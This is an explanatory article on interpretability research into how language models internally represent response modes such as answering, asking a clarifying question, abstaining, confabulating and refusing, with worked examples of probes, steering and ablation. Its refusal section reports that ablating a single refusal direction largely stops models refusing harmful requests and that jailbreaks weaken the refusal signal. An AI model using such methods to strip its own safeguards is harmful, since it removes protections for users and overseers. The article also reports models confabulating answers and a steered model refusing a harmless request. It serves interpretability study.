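# How language models internally represent which mode of response they are in

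## What a response mode is and how to look for one inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, based on everything before it. Its response mode is the kind of thing it is doing in its output, such as answering a question, asking one back, refusing, planning, explaining, or talking as an invented character. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, have begun to look for internal states that go with particular modes. They also want to know whether these states cause the modes. A state that only accompanies refusal might help someone predict a refusal, but changing that state would not cause or prevent one.

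A language model can respond to the same request in different modes. If a user asks for a cheerful message to a friend whose father has just died, the model could answer by writing the message, first ask whether the friend likes jokes at bad moments, or refuse on the grounds that cheerfulness would hurt. If an earlier instruction cast it as an old sea captain, it could also play that character and reply in the captain's voice. Modes can overlap, since the captain may also refuse.

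Researchers need a way to decide which mode a reply belongs to. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models mildly awkward requests of this sort and sorted the replies under six labels, including full compliance, partial compliance, refusal and asking a clarifying question instead of answering. The same six models labelled the replies from the text alone, and the final label was the most common one among the five models that had not written the reply. Their agreement was 0.89 when the request came with added pressure but only 0.53 on the plain version. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Any tool that learns to recognise a mode is trained on labels like these, so errors in the labels carry over to the tool.

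### Topic, style and character

A mode is different from the topic of the prompt, since models refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones. Refused questions about bombs differ from answered questions about cooking in both topic and mode, so an internal state that separates the two groups may have nothing to do with refusing.

A response mode is also separate from the surface form of the reply. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found an internal direction in two small models that controls which language they write in. In one example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused a harmful query in Spanish. When Srivastav pushed its internal state along the language direction, the model still refused, but in English. A single example is weak evidence for a general separation, but it illustrates what one would look like, with the words changing completely while the mode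 stays the same.

A response mode also differs from a lasting character trait, because a trait belongs to a model across many conversations and a mode is how the model responds on one occasion. In Jalal-Kamali's comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 60 of 100 plain requests with a clarifying question and Llama 3.3 70B answered 42 that way, while none of the other four models did so more than five times. Those rates are traits. The mode varied from request to request even though the weights stayed the same, with Llama asking a clarifying question on 42 requests and complying fully with 57.

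### Where to look: the moment before the reply

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes through a stack of layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. At the first layer, this vector holds little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, each activation is a list of 8,192 numbers.

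Language models are usually trained in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text and may well follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. The second produces a post-trained model, which treats the prompt as a message and replies as an assistant. Its default character, the Assistant, is arguably a mode itself. Most experiments on modes such as refusing or asking the user a question use post-trained models, because post-training does much to shape when these modes occur.

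In a chat, the software wraps the user's message in marker tokens, the last of which opens the model's turn. This last prompt token is the response-onset position. The model produces the first token of its reply from here, so it is a natural place to look for traces of any decision about the reply. Attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others, uses only the current and earlier positions, so an activation here cannot contain anything from the reply.

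In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues showed that a model's internal representations tend to group requests by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, but by whether the model will refuse at the last token of the whole prompt. The two positions are only a few formatting tokens apart. To compare them, the researchers used harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The accepted harmful requests tended to be grouped with other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but were closer to other accepted requests at the end of the prompt.

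One limitation of the response-onset position is that its activation is fixed for a given prompt, while the reply varies because models usually pick tokens with some randomness. If a model refuses a borderline request six times in ten, the activation can at best encode the probability of refusal, not whether a particular reply will be a refusal. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) shows the same limitation in predicting reply length from the last prompt token. Repeated replies to the same maths problem differed from their median length by 30 tokens or more on average, and no prediction from the prompt alone can remove that error. Predictions from activations later in the reply were more accurate than simply counting down from the first estimate in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The model's state keeps changing as it writes, and its response mode could change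 too.

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of a prompt full of worked examples into a prompt without any, and the model still performed the task. They called this activation a task vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to a small number of attention heads and named it a function vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, examined the other formatting tokens of such prompts in Google's Gemma 3 models. A simple classifier could identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt. Copying the activation of the token just before the answer usually made the model do the task, but copying the activations of most of the other tokens did not reliably do so.

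### Probes, steering and ablation

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, usually scaled to length 1. To measure how far an activation h extends along a direction v, researchers multiply their matching entries and add the results, which gives the dot product h·v. Most experiments rely on the assumption, stated in the preliminaries of *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), that behaviours such as refusal lie along approximately linear directions. If they do, h·v can measure how strongly the model represents the behaviour.

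A linear probe finds such a direction by training. Researchers collect activations from many prompts, label each with the mode of the reply that followed, and fit weights w and an offset b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes close to 1 for one mode and to 0 for the other. The model itself stays as it was. A probe this simple can do little computing of its own, so success suggests that the information was already there in a plain form. It can also succeed by accident. With 8,192 numbers per activation and only 100 examples, as Jalal-Kamali points out, a probe will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. Only the score on held-back examples counts, and that score has to beat what the same procedure achieves on shuffled labels.

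The difference of means is cruder and needs no training. Average the activations for mode A, average those for mode B, subtract, and scale the result to length 1:

v = (mean(mode A) − mean(mode B)) / ‖mean(mode A) − mean(mode B)‖

Once researchers have a direction v, they can steer along it or ablate it. Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv while the model writes, where α sets the strength and sign of the push. Ablation replaces h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Later layers can add the removed part back, so some experimenters ablate at every layer.

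### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of 8,192. Three prompts that led a model to ask back gave (4, 6), (5, 4) and (6, 5), and three that led it to answer gave (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0). The two means are (5, 5) and (2, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so

v = (3, 4) / 5 = (0.6, 0.8).

The average "asks back" activation extends 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 along v, and the average "answers" activation extends 2. We can use the halfway point, 4.5, as a cut-off.

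A new prompt gives h = (4, 1), which extends 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2 along v. This is below the cut-off, so we predict that the model will answer. Steering with α = 5, the distance between the two means, changes the activation to (4, 1) + (3, 4) = (7, 5). This extends 8.2 along v, further than the average "asks back" case. If v drives the behaviour, the model should now ask a question.

Steering has also turned the activation by about 21 degrees and increased its length from 4.1 to 8.6. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) treats the change in direction and the change in length as separate interventions. It finds that, for the concepts it studies, the information lies mainly in the activation's direction and less in its length. A value of α is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the normal length of the model's activations at that layer.

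For ablation, take a different prompt with h = (6, 3). It extends 3.6 + 2.4 = 6 along v and so reads as "asks back". Removing that part gives

(6, 3) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8),

which extends exactly 0 along v. But 0 is not a neutral value here, because the average "answers" activation extends 2. The ablation has overshot, and a model that now answers may be responding to a push towards answering and not only to the absence of a signal for asking back. Srivastav uses a variant that measures from the overall mean of the activations, which in this example is (3.5, 3). It leaves the activation at (5.1, 1.8), extending 4.5 along v, halfway between the two modes.

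### Sparse autoencoder features and the Jacobian lens

Probes and mean differences need someone to name the mode beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does without labels. It is a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of directions while using only a few of them at a time. An encoder turns h into a long list z made up mostly of zeros, a decoder computes the copy ĥ = b + Dz, and training minimises the average of

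‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z),

where the first term penalises errors in the copy, Ω(z) penalises the use of many entries, and λ sets the balance. Each column of D is a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. This objective rewards good copies and short lists, which is not the same as rewarding the discovery of real concepts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, warn that one concept may split across several features, or that a narrow feature may take over part of a broader one, so an inactive feature does not prove that the information is missing. The simpler recipe can also work better. In a test of controlling output language that they cite, a plain difference of means scored 84.5 against 42.3 for the sparse autoencoder version, though the two settings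 used different layers.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a list of words. If one nudges an activation at some layer, the final-layer activations at that position and at every later one shift slightly in response. The Jacobian is the matrix that records those sensitivities. On a single prompt it would partly reflect the peculiarities of that prompt, so *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages it over token positions and a thousand prompts:

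J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(this layer, position t), for all t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's own unembedding gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In an invited commentary on the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. The basic form of the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so it can only hint at some modes, such as being about to ask a clarifying question. Its lists are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

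### Five tests

A good case that an internal state is the mode, or part of what produces it, has to answer five questions:

1. Can researchers read the mode before the reply starts?
2. Does the reading beat one that uses the prompt alone?
3. Does adding the direction produce the behaviour?
4. Does removing the direction stop it?
5. Does a random direction do nothing?

Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct passes most of these.

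Researchers can easily forget to compare a probe with what the prompt alone predicts. Prompts that lead a model to ask a question tend to be vaguer than prompts it answers, and any competent model represents vagueness, so a probe may score well by detecting vague prompts. To check for this, they can predict the mode from simple features of the text, or train the same probe on a different model that didn't write the replies. In Merzouk and colleagues' reply-length data for Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems, a constant guess missed the true length by 58.7 tokens on average. Surface features of the prompt reduced the error to 50.5, and the probe reduced it to 42.3, so surface features alone gave half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess.

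A probe can predict the response mode better than the prompt alone does and still detect something shallower than a mode. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that separates declining to answer from answering wrongly. The ten tokens that score highest along it are all versions of "as". The model's refusals nearly always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe mostly detects the upcoming first word. It can predict refusals with that opening but might well miss one that opens differently, and we can infer little from it about whether the model represents its own ignorance.

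Some states can be read from a model's activations, but adding their direction doesn't change its behaviour as expected. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after realising a gain or loss than when it exists only on paper. Walsh and Barkett built a direction in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, and it separated the two situations on held-out prompts. They then steered along it, at strengths from −50 to +150, while the model chose how much to bet. The median change in the bet was zero at every strength, and the small average increases appeared in both steering directions. If the model's bets depended on the distinction, they did not do so in a way that this direction could control.

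A model's internal state can track its output without affecting it, as a scoreboard tracks a game. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) makes this comparison and describes a state that did affect the output. Claude silently picked a sport, and the J-lens showed "Soccer" before Claude replied. When the researchers replaced that pattern with an equally strong "Rugby" pattern, Claude named rugby.

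According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), a direction that reliably mediates a behaviour should induce it when added and suppress it when ablated. A direction can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not used before the edit, so success at adding did not reveal how the model normally worked. Ablation can fail to suppress a behaviour that the direction does mediate, because a model with two routes to the behaviour may still produce it when one is removed. Agreement between the two tests is much better evidence than either result alone.

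Any large enough push will disturb a network, so experimenters repeat the intervention with a random direction of the same size as a control. The two-dimensional example is a poor illustration of this control, because a random direction in a plane usually overlaps substantially with v. In the 2,048 dimensions of Srivastav's models, the typical overlap is about 2 per cent. Steering Qwen 3.5-2B from English towards Chinese at layer 18 made 99.4 per cent of the characters Chinese, against 2.7 per cent for random directions of equal size. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, however, random pushes also shifted the language somewhat. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, reports erratic changes in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct even when both directions defining the plane were random. Random directions that have no effect at one layer or in one model may therefore have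 an effect in another, so the control has to use the same model, layer and strength as the effect it is checking.

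## Answering, asking a question back, or admitting ignorance

When a request is unclear, a model can guess what the user meant or ask. If it cannot answer a question, it can admit that or make something up. These choices suit a search for internal states because the same model often chooses differently on similar prompts. Jalal-Kamali studied asking back by comparing the behaviour of six models and then examining the internals of one, Llama 3.3 70B.

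### Six models and the same 300 requests

The requests come in three groups of 100, and each has a plain version and a version with added pressure. A plain request in the first group might ask the model to comfort a grieving friend, and the pressured version adds that it should be excessively cheerful. The second group asks for advice, such as whether to phone an ex, and the pressured version demands step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The third group also asks for advice, and the pressured version adds an instruction to leave ethics out. The six models also labelled the replies, using a prompt that did not name the model that wrote each one.

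The table gives the number of replies out of 100.

| Model | Asked back (first group, plain) | Declined but offered an alternative (first group, pressured) | Answered but withheld its reasoning (second group, pressured) | Resisted leaving ethics out (third group, pressured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 91 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 89 | 99 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
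| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 gave its advice but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 requests. Jalal-Kamali created the label for this kind of reply after reading GPT-5's replies in a trial run, so the 99 partly reflects a label designed to fit that model. Even so, the label fit none of the 500 replies from the other five models.

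Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 also resisted in different ways when told to leave ethics out. In 17 of the 25 cases where Opus resisted, it gave the practical advice but objected to the instruction. In 16 of the 21 cases where GPT-5 resisted, it withheld the practical advice. DeepSeek-R1 never resisted, but its replies include its reasoning, and in 83 of 100 cases it raised the ethical concern there, set it aside as the user had asked, and left it out of the final answer.

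How often replies asked a question back depended heavily on the wording. Under pressure, no reply in the first group was labeled as asking one. The added instructions give more detail about what the user wants, which may leave less to ask about.

The label is also slightly broader than its name, since it covers off-task replies as well as clarifying questions. The judges saw a note on what each request was meant to test, which influenced them somewhat. When they judged a sample of 216 replies again, they reproduced 96.3 per cent of their labels with the note and 86.6 per cent without it.

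### Reading the choice before the reply

Llama's 42 to 58 split gave Jalal-Kamali enough examples of both modes to train a linear probe. For each of the 100 plain requests, he recorded the activation at the response-onset position in every fourth layer. He trained the probe to distinguish the requests that led Llama to ask a question back from the rest. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of request, so guessing scores 0.5 even though one kind is more common. All scores come from requests held out of training.

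The probe scored 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20. From layer 36 to layer 76, it stayed between 0.83 and its peak of 0.866. The model has 80 layers, so the information is present before the halfway point.

To check whether the scores could be due to chance, Jalal-Kamali repeated the procedure 200 times for each layer with shuffled labels. From layer 16 onwards, the real score was higher than all 200 shuffled ones, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005, the smallest possible with 200 shuffles. Layers 4 to 12 also passed, but with higher p-values. The 0.63 at layer 0 is not among the scores that passed.

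The probe could still have scored well by detecting vague prompts. So Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe, with the same labels, on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model that had written none of the replies. This control probe, which could use only information about the prompt, reached 0.72.

The probe on the 70B model beats guessing by 0.366, and the probe on the 1B model beats it by 0.22, about 60 per cent of that margin. Without the control, all of the 0.366 would seem to come from the probe reading Llama's decision.

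The remaining 0.146 is harder to interpret because a 70B model probably represents a prompt, including its vagueness, in more detail than a 1B model does. Part of this margin may therefore reflect information about the prompt rather than Llama's own decision. A tighter control would use a model of about the same size that tends to answer these requests directly. If a probe on that model also reached 0.87, no margin would be left to attribute to Llama's decision.

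*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfectly accurate probe can be misleading. A probe on Qwen3-14B distinguished three kinds of reasoning problem with 100 per cent accuracy. But each kind came from its own dataset, with its own format, and a probe that identified the dataset also scored 100 per cent. When the researchers removed the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the reply length from the activations, accuracy fell to chance.

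That fall is less informative than it looks, because dataset and kind of reasoning matched perfectly. Removing one was bound to remove the other, so Qwen may or may not represent the kind of reasoning as well. The steering test is better evidence that the probe's success meant little, since pushing activations from one kind of reasoning towards another had no clearly greater effect than pushing them in random directions (p = 0.286). Jalal-Kamali's 100 requests all come from one set, which avoids this confound.

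The prompt alone sometimes predicts whether a model's answer will be correct better than the activations do. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline built from four measures of difficulty, such as prompt length and the number of premises, beat every probe on the activation before the answer when tested on data unlike the training data.

### Changing the choice

Jalal-Kamali next tested whether the state affects the behaviour. He computed the difference of means at layer 40 from 50 of the requests, then added it at every token position while Llama replied to the other 50. At the highest strength, α = 12, the added vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer, which has length 12.1.

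| Steering strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that ask back | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

Without steering, the model asked a question back in 40 per cent of replies, the middle value in the sweep. The strongest steering in one direction roughly doubled that rate, and the strongest in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. The replies stayed fluent, and at α = 12 those that asked back contained several questions. The sweep had no random-direction control, which matters when steering is this strong. Still, a general disturbance is unlikely to raise the rate steadily when the vector is added and lower it steadily when the vector is subtracted.

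The ablation experiment did include a random-direction control. Jalal-Kamali removed the fitted direction at all 80 layers, and the number of replies that asked a question back fell from 21 of 50 to 9. He then swapped the two halves of the data, fitting a new direction on the requests he had just tested and testing it on the others, and the number fell from 23 of 50 to 5. Removing a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 replies each time but barely changed how many asked a question back, with counts of 19 and 23. The two fitted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions score close to 0.

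Llama still asked a question back on some requests after the ablation, which may have left another copy of the same information intact. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed probe directions from small sequence models and then trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were as accurate as the old ones. This can happen if an activation stores the same value twice, as in (y, y). Deleting the first entry gives (0, y), and a new probe can read the second.

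Jiang studied tasks such as tracking nested brackets, and removed directions from one layer at a time. Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at every layer, which stops later layers from restoring it but would not remove a copy of the information stored along a different direction. The fall from 21 to 9 therefore shows that Llama's behaviour is sensitive to this direction, but not that Llama had lost the information or needs it to ask. The ablation may also have overshot, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

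Steering works much less well in some other models. *AmbiSteer* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on ambiguous questions about pictures. With Qwen3-VL, steering alone produced clarifying questions 3 per cent of the time, an instruction in the prompt produced them 44 per cent of the time, and the two together reached 92 per cent. These models almost never asked for clarification to begin with, whereas Llama already did so on 40 per cent of its test requests. Perhaps steering can strengthen a tendency that the prompt has already set up but can't easily create one, though the models and tasks differ too much to be sure.

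Jalal-Kamali's internal results come from 100 short requests, one model and one pair of modes. They are good evidence that Llama has a direction that influences whether it asks or answers. It is unknown whether the same direction would work on coding tasks or medical questions, or in another model.

### A reason for a mode and the mode itself

Even for these 100 requests, the probe, steering and ablation don't show whether the direction represents the decision to ask or only a reason to ask. Suppose it represents how vague the request is, and vagueness tends to make Llama ask. A probe along the direction would then predict asking, adding the direction would make Llama ask more, and removing it would make Llama ask less, even if the decision to ask happened somewhere else in the model.

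To separate the response mode from the reason for it, researchers have to hold the reason fixed. For example, they can compare a model's internal states on equally vague requests, some of which it answers and some of which it asks about. A state that represents only vagueness should look the same in both groups.

Models often answer a question when they have reason to ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models caught between 60 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5 per cent of them. The first result overstates the models' ability to detect ambiguity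 a little, because several also called most of the clear questions ambiguous, but judging ambiguity poorly would not prevent a model from asking more often.

Question ambiguity is also easy to detect in a model's activations. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes told ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91 to 97 per cent accuracy. Probes that used only a few entries of the activation, sometimes a single one, were nearly as accurate.

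Zhang and colleagues could also steer the models from answering towards declining or asking for clarification. They built their steering direction by comparing ambiguous questions that the model had declined or asked about with clear questions that it had answered. The two sets differ in ambiguity as well as in response mode, so the direction may contain some of each. Comparing ambiguous questions that the model had answered with ambiguous questions that it had not would have come closer to isolating the mode.

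### Questions that have no answer

Admitting ignorance allows a cleaner comparison, because a question can be unanswerable whether or not the model says so. In a test of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,369 questions, a linear probe at the response-onset position distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4 per cent balanced accuracy by about layer 15. Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones. A probe for whether it would correctly decline never got above 74.1 per cent.

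On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay a little further towards the unanswerable end of the direction than the ones it declined. This is slight evidence against the idea that the model answers when its internal signal of unanswerability is weak.

The probe's 97.4 per cent score may partly reflect a difference in style, because the answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets while the builders of the test set collected the unanswerable ones separately. The model also declined about 27 per cent of the answerable questions, slightly more than its rate on the unanswerable ones. Declining an answerable question isn't necessarily a mistake, since an 8B model may not know the answer. But the similar rates suggest that whether an answer exists has little to do with whether this model declines. A small model with 3 billion parameters judged the replies. Nobody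 intervened on the activations, so the experiment can't show whether the answerability signal affects the model's behaviour.

Models that reason at length before answering have a similar gap. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five such models maths problems with missing or impossible conditions, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so least often, on 17 per cent of the problems, and Qwen3-14B most often, on 54 per cent. Probes on the activations became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most exceeded 80 per cent by the end. In some of the failures, the model reasoned in circles until it ran out of space. When the researchers interrupted the model in these cases and asked for an immediate answer, it could produce a correct "I don't know" at some point in more than half of them.

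Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that settle the matter. Just before the reply, they compared the scores of two sets of possible first tokens:

Δ = (highest score among tokens that open an answer) − (highest score among tokens that open an admission of ignorance).

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model did next in 97.6 per cent of cases, across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, 27 per cent of unanswerable questions had a Δ of zero or more.

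The residual stream is a sum, so Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from each attention head and each MLP sublayer, the part of a layer that processes one token position at a time. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore track how Δ built up through the layers. It rose in favour of answering for the first 80 per cent of the layers, even when the model ended up abstaining. After that, it fell sharply when the model abstained, but kept rising for a while when the model wrongly answered. On this account, the model starts with a push to answer, and the later correction is often too weak to overcome it.

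The researchers tested this by amplifying the components that favour abstaining. Multiplying their output by up to 3 reduced the rate of wrong answers from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but raised the rate of wrong abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Many wrong answers remained even when the output was multiplied by 1,000. A tenfold increase in the output of the components that favour answering eliminated nearly all wrong abstentions.

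Two results fit the account less well. When the researchers removed the components that supposedly favour answering, the models answered more often. These components seem to help tell the two kinds of question apart as well as push towards an answer. Before any intervention, the models also wrongly abstained about as often as they wrongly answered, which a weak correction towards abstaining can't explain.

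In other experiments, the reason for a response mode is hard to separate from the mode itself. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. They used a single direction both to detect unanswerable questions and to control whether the models abstained. Adding it made the models abstain on about 96 per cent of all questions, including answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced abstention to 19.4 per cent on unanswerable questions and 2.0 per cent on answerable ones.

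This need not conflict with the gap in Llama 3.1 8B. From many candidate directions, Lavi and colleagues chose the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable", the word the prompt told the models to write when the passage lacked the answer. They therefore selected a direction for its effect on the output, whereas a probe for answerability need not find a direction that has one. Their result shows that some direction related to unanswerability can produce abstention, but not how much a model relies on that direction without intervention.

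### Declining or making up an answer

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares two ways a model can respond when it lacks a fact. It can decline to answer, or it can confabulate, which means giving a fluent and confident answer that is wrong. The model fails to answer correctly in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting failure alone.

The study used 784 factual questions, some about events after the models' training data ended. It compared each probe with the best of four baselines that used only the question and its category. The probe beat that baseline by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the noise. All 147 of Qwen's refusals concerned events after its training data ended. Among questions about such events, Qwen's margin rose to 9.6 points. The activations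 of Qwen and Gemma therefore contain information about the coming response that these baselines don't capture.

In Qwen, the refusal direction seems to represent mainly the opening of a refusal, as the cluster of "as" tokens already suggested. When the activation at the response-onset position was pushed once along this direction, by slightly less than its own length, 97 per cent of the replies that had been confabulations opened like refusals, but only 30 per cent were refusals. The others began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer anyway. Forcing the model to start with those opening words, without changing its activations, produced about the same proportion of real refusals. In Gemma, pushes shorter than the activation turned 30 to 40 per cent of confabulations into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 per cent for random directions.

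Pushing Qwen away from refusing along this direction turned most of its refusals into wrong answers, so the model mostly could not have answered correctly even if it had not refused. The same push left 93 per cent of its correct answers correct. The direction has much more to do with how the reply starts than with what the model knows, so it is closer to representing the mode of response than the reason for it.

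A sparse autoencoder also revealed a feature for the refusal opening in Qwen, but none that marked confabulation. Qwen may attempt an answer by default and decline only when something triggers a refusal. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which decline by default unless features for familiar names suppress the refusal. Llama 3.2 3B also appears to decline by default, since it declined 97.5 per cent of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly. Its post-training included a stage that trained it to decline questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage.

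## Refusing

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) presented evidence that a single direction in a model's activations governs which of the two it does. The study covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones, measured at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. Suppressing the resulting direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

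This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered nearly all of the harmless ones, so the two groups differed in harmfulness as well as in response mode. In the yoga reply, steering may have made Gemma refuse and then supply a reason, or it may have made Gemma treat yoga as harmful and refuse for that reason. Arditi and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a direction that only produced those phrases would have scored well too.

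### Harmfulness and refusal as separate states

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They built a harmfulness direction from activations at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from activations at the response-onset position. Steering the models along either direction made them refuse harmless instructions, so the effect on ordinary requests could not distinguish the two directions.

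They therefore added a question to each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if not. Steering harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The second result is weaker than it looks. In reply to a reader's question, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that "refusal" in this test meant answering "No", which is also the correct answer for a harmless request. The model may have still judged the request harmless, or steering may have favoured "No" regardless of its judgement. The change to "Certainly" is more informative, because a push towards refusing would not produce it.

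Harmfulness directions also varied more across categories of risk than refusal directions did. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, reduced the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changed its harmfulness signal. A model can therefore answer a request that it still internally represents as harmful, much as Llama 3.1 8B answered questions that it internally represented as unanswerable.

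The last token of an instruction can differ between harmful and harmless prompts for trivial reasons. In the data behind *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), 84 per cent of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19 per cent of the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 training runs, the final token largely explained how far activations extended along the harmfulness direction. A similar imbalance could produce some of the grouping by harmfulness that Zhao and colleagues found at this position, though it would not easily explain the change to "Certainly". *HARC* (2026) also extracts two directions at the same two positions and uses the same kind of comparison, so its results could be affected in the same way.

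### When the decision becomes readable

If refusal forms after the instruction ends, a probe should detect it more accurately at the response-onset position than at the end of the user's turn. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two positions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The study trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish refused from answered requests, using 256 requests. It scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random refused request above a random answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

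| Model and layer | End of the user's turn | Response-onset position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 25 | 0.981 | 0.990 |

In the early and middle layers, the end of the user's turn scored about the same as the response-onset position or marginally better. From layer 15 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen, the response-onset position scored higher at every layer, and its lead grew with depth. The differences in the table look tiny because both scores are close to the maximum, but the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 1.2 per cent at the end of the user's turn to 0.2 per cent at response onset in Llama, and roughly halved in Qwen.

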